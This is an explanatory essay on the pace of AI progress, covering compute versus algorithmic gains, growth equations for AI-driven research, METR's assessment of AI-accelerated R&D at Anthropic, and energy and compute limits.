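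Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This could explain why outsiders attribute only about half of the growth to algorithms. If compute had really grown twofold a year and total effective compute had still grown as fast as estimated, the share of algorithms would be 75% instead of 46%. However, overestimating compute by the same factor every year would not change this share, because the factor would cancel out of the growth rate.

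### What happens if spending slows

Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizons grow in proportion to effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If that is right and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, we can calculate how slower growth in compute would affect the doubling time, which METR put at 131 days for 2023–2025.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time of time horizons |
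|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 131 days |
| 2-fold a year | 185 days |
| 1.3-fold a year (fixed budget, cheaper hardware) | 237 days |
| None | 286 days |

Growth would slow by about half and remain exponential. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need computing power to test them. In the extreme case, developers with fixed compute could find only improvements that do not depend on scale. If those improvements continued at their historical rate, time horizons would double every 11 years.

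So far, customers have been paying for the growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Revenue cannot keep growing this fast for long. At the 2025 rate, the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 would become about $10 trillion in three years, nearly a tenth of the world economy. Hiring has a similar limit, because a company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.3-fold a year would have over 300,000 after five years.

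### The growth equation

AI could replace some of these inputs by doing the research itself. Economists usually model this with the equation that Moravec used, plus a constant k:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the level of AI technology, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly that level affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of kA^(r − 1). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the second takes 2^(1 − r) years.

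| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.9 years | 13.9 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years | After 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |

Early data can hardly distinguish these cases. The first two doublings take 2.07 years with r = 0.9 and 1.93 years with r = 1.1, a difference of less than two months.

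Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge case, since there is no obvious reason for an exponent to be exactly 1. That makes it puzzling that so many technologies have improved exponentially for decades. A fuller version of the equation resolves the puzzle by including research effort, R:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the speed of growth. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows. But if research effort grows at a constant rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λg/β. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by increasing their research effort in this way.

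If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour, so R grows in proportion to A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Growth can now continue without hiring more researchers, but it stays at a steady exponential rate only if λ happens to equal β.

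### Why growth might become exponential again

Ord thinks this equation makes the choice look too stark, because under it any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If progress is instead proportional to A × log A, as Kurzweil suggested, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew.

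Ord's more important objection is that improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help, and Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity by then, however large the gain in each round.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If we add the rule that no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings are unchanged and take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, 16-fold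 a year, but stays finite.

Ord considers a path like this quite plausible for AI. Growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each round, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. The doubling time would therefore be constant at first, fall during the acceleration, and then stay constant at a shorter value until growth began to level off.

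The shape also depends on what A measures. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR uses. Such a model might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

### Two returns that must both exceed one

Tadepalli tried to measure whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of people and computers. The model includes two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces on tasks it can already do with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

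Greater efficiency alone is not enough because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does half the work at unlimited speed, staff can concentrate on the other half, and the pace of research at most doubles. Tadepalli's main estimates assume AI can make up for some of the missing human work, which raises the limit to about sixfold. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because the same computers supply a fixed amount of AI labour that has to be spread over more and more tasks.

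Each condition takes the form of a return on research effort:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling. Logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort give an estimated return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

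For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons. From how the hours of work in METR's task set are distributed across task lengths, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. But the 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The calculation also assumes that only a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which OpenAI's internal results contradict.

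When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Changing a single input also moves the efficiency estimate a lot. The estimate is about 2.1 with Ho and colleagues' sixfold efficiency gain, but falls to 0.1 with only the gains that do not depend on scale. It is 0.8 if research effort includes computing power for experiments. Measuring effort by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grows by about 23% a year, raises it to 4.4.

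Forethought concluded in 2025 that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would allow an explosion. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months. The same report cites a broader survey of algorithms, in which nearly half of the types studied saw basically no gain in efficiency over several decades. Language models have done much better, but the survey shows that fields can run out of improvements.

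### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Companies' own figures are hard to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A formula like Douglas and Verstyuk's gives a rough correction. If coding was half of the job and has an exponent of 0.5, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8, assuming the code is as good as before. Staff surveys are little better. METR (2026) criticised the one in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

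The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

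Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's contribution would equal 80% of the old pace of progress if the pace has doubled, or about a third of it if the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4. nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, fits METR's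 view of late 2025 but not its estimate for the following autumn.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's model. The assessment is still worth more than a company's description of itself, because METR saw the data and described what it could not publish.

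Even a reliable doubling would not show that r is above 1, because AI might double the speed of research once and then add nothing more, as an ordinary tool does. Ord notes that a constant speed-up leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. Growth would feed on itself only if research kept speeding up as the models improved, and the published data cover too short a period to tell. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw early signs that this could soon change.

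### Experiments, chips and energy

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Over several years, physical limits matter more.

The nearest limit is probably computing power for experiments. An AI researcher with a thousand ideas still has to test them, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research, and their results conflict. Labour replaced it easily when they counted all research computing, but not at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. Forethought answers that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so AI could do more of them on the same computers. This helps most if small experiments predict what will work in large models, but Gundlach and colleagues'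 results suggest that the most valuable improvements need scale.

Training a new model can take months, which sets a minimum time between generations unless AI also shortens the training. Some improvements take far longer. Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades to develop. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

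Training data may be a limit too, and Ord thinks progress could stall on work whose answers a computer cannot check.

The energy needed for continued growth is easier to calculate. At the recent rate of improvement in Koomey's law, a given amount of electricity powers about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and training runs stay the same length, the power they need grows about 3.5-fold a year. If a training run now needs one gigawatt, one five years later would need nearly 500 gigawatts, which is roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. AI chips may improve faster than this, and developers can train for longer or use several sites, but these measures would sustain the growth for only a few more years.

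### Could any fixed rate hold?

Growth in compute therefore has to slow, probably within a few years, while AI's contribution to research seems to be rising. These two changes could roughly cancel out. If growth in compute fell from 4.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year but algorithms improved twice as fast as before, time horizons would keep doubling every 131 days, on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption. The points would stay on a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so anyone looking only at the chart would think the same law still held.

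Growth that depends on spending stops speeding up when the money runs out, whereas growth that depends on AI research could accelerate further, or fade if ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves. A fixed doubling time cannot describe both. A formula that predicts the doubling time from growth in compute, the efficiency of algorithms and AI's share of the research might, but it needs data that companies mostly keep private.

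Some of that data may become public. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that developers report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power, and gives initial figures for Anthropic. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli would start with efficiency, because knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model's results about an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined.
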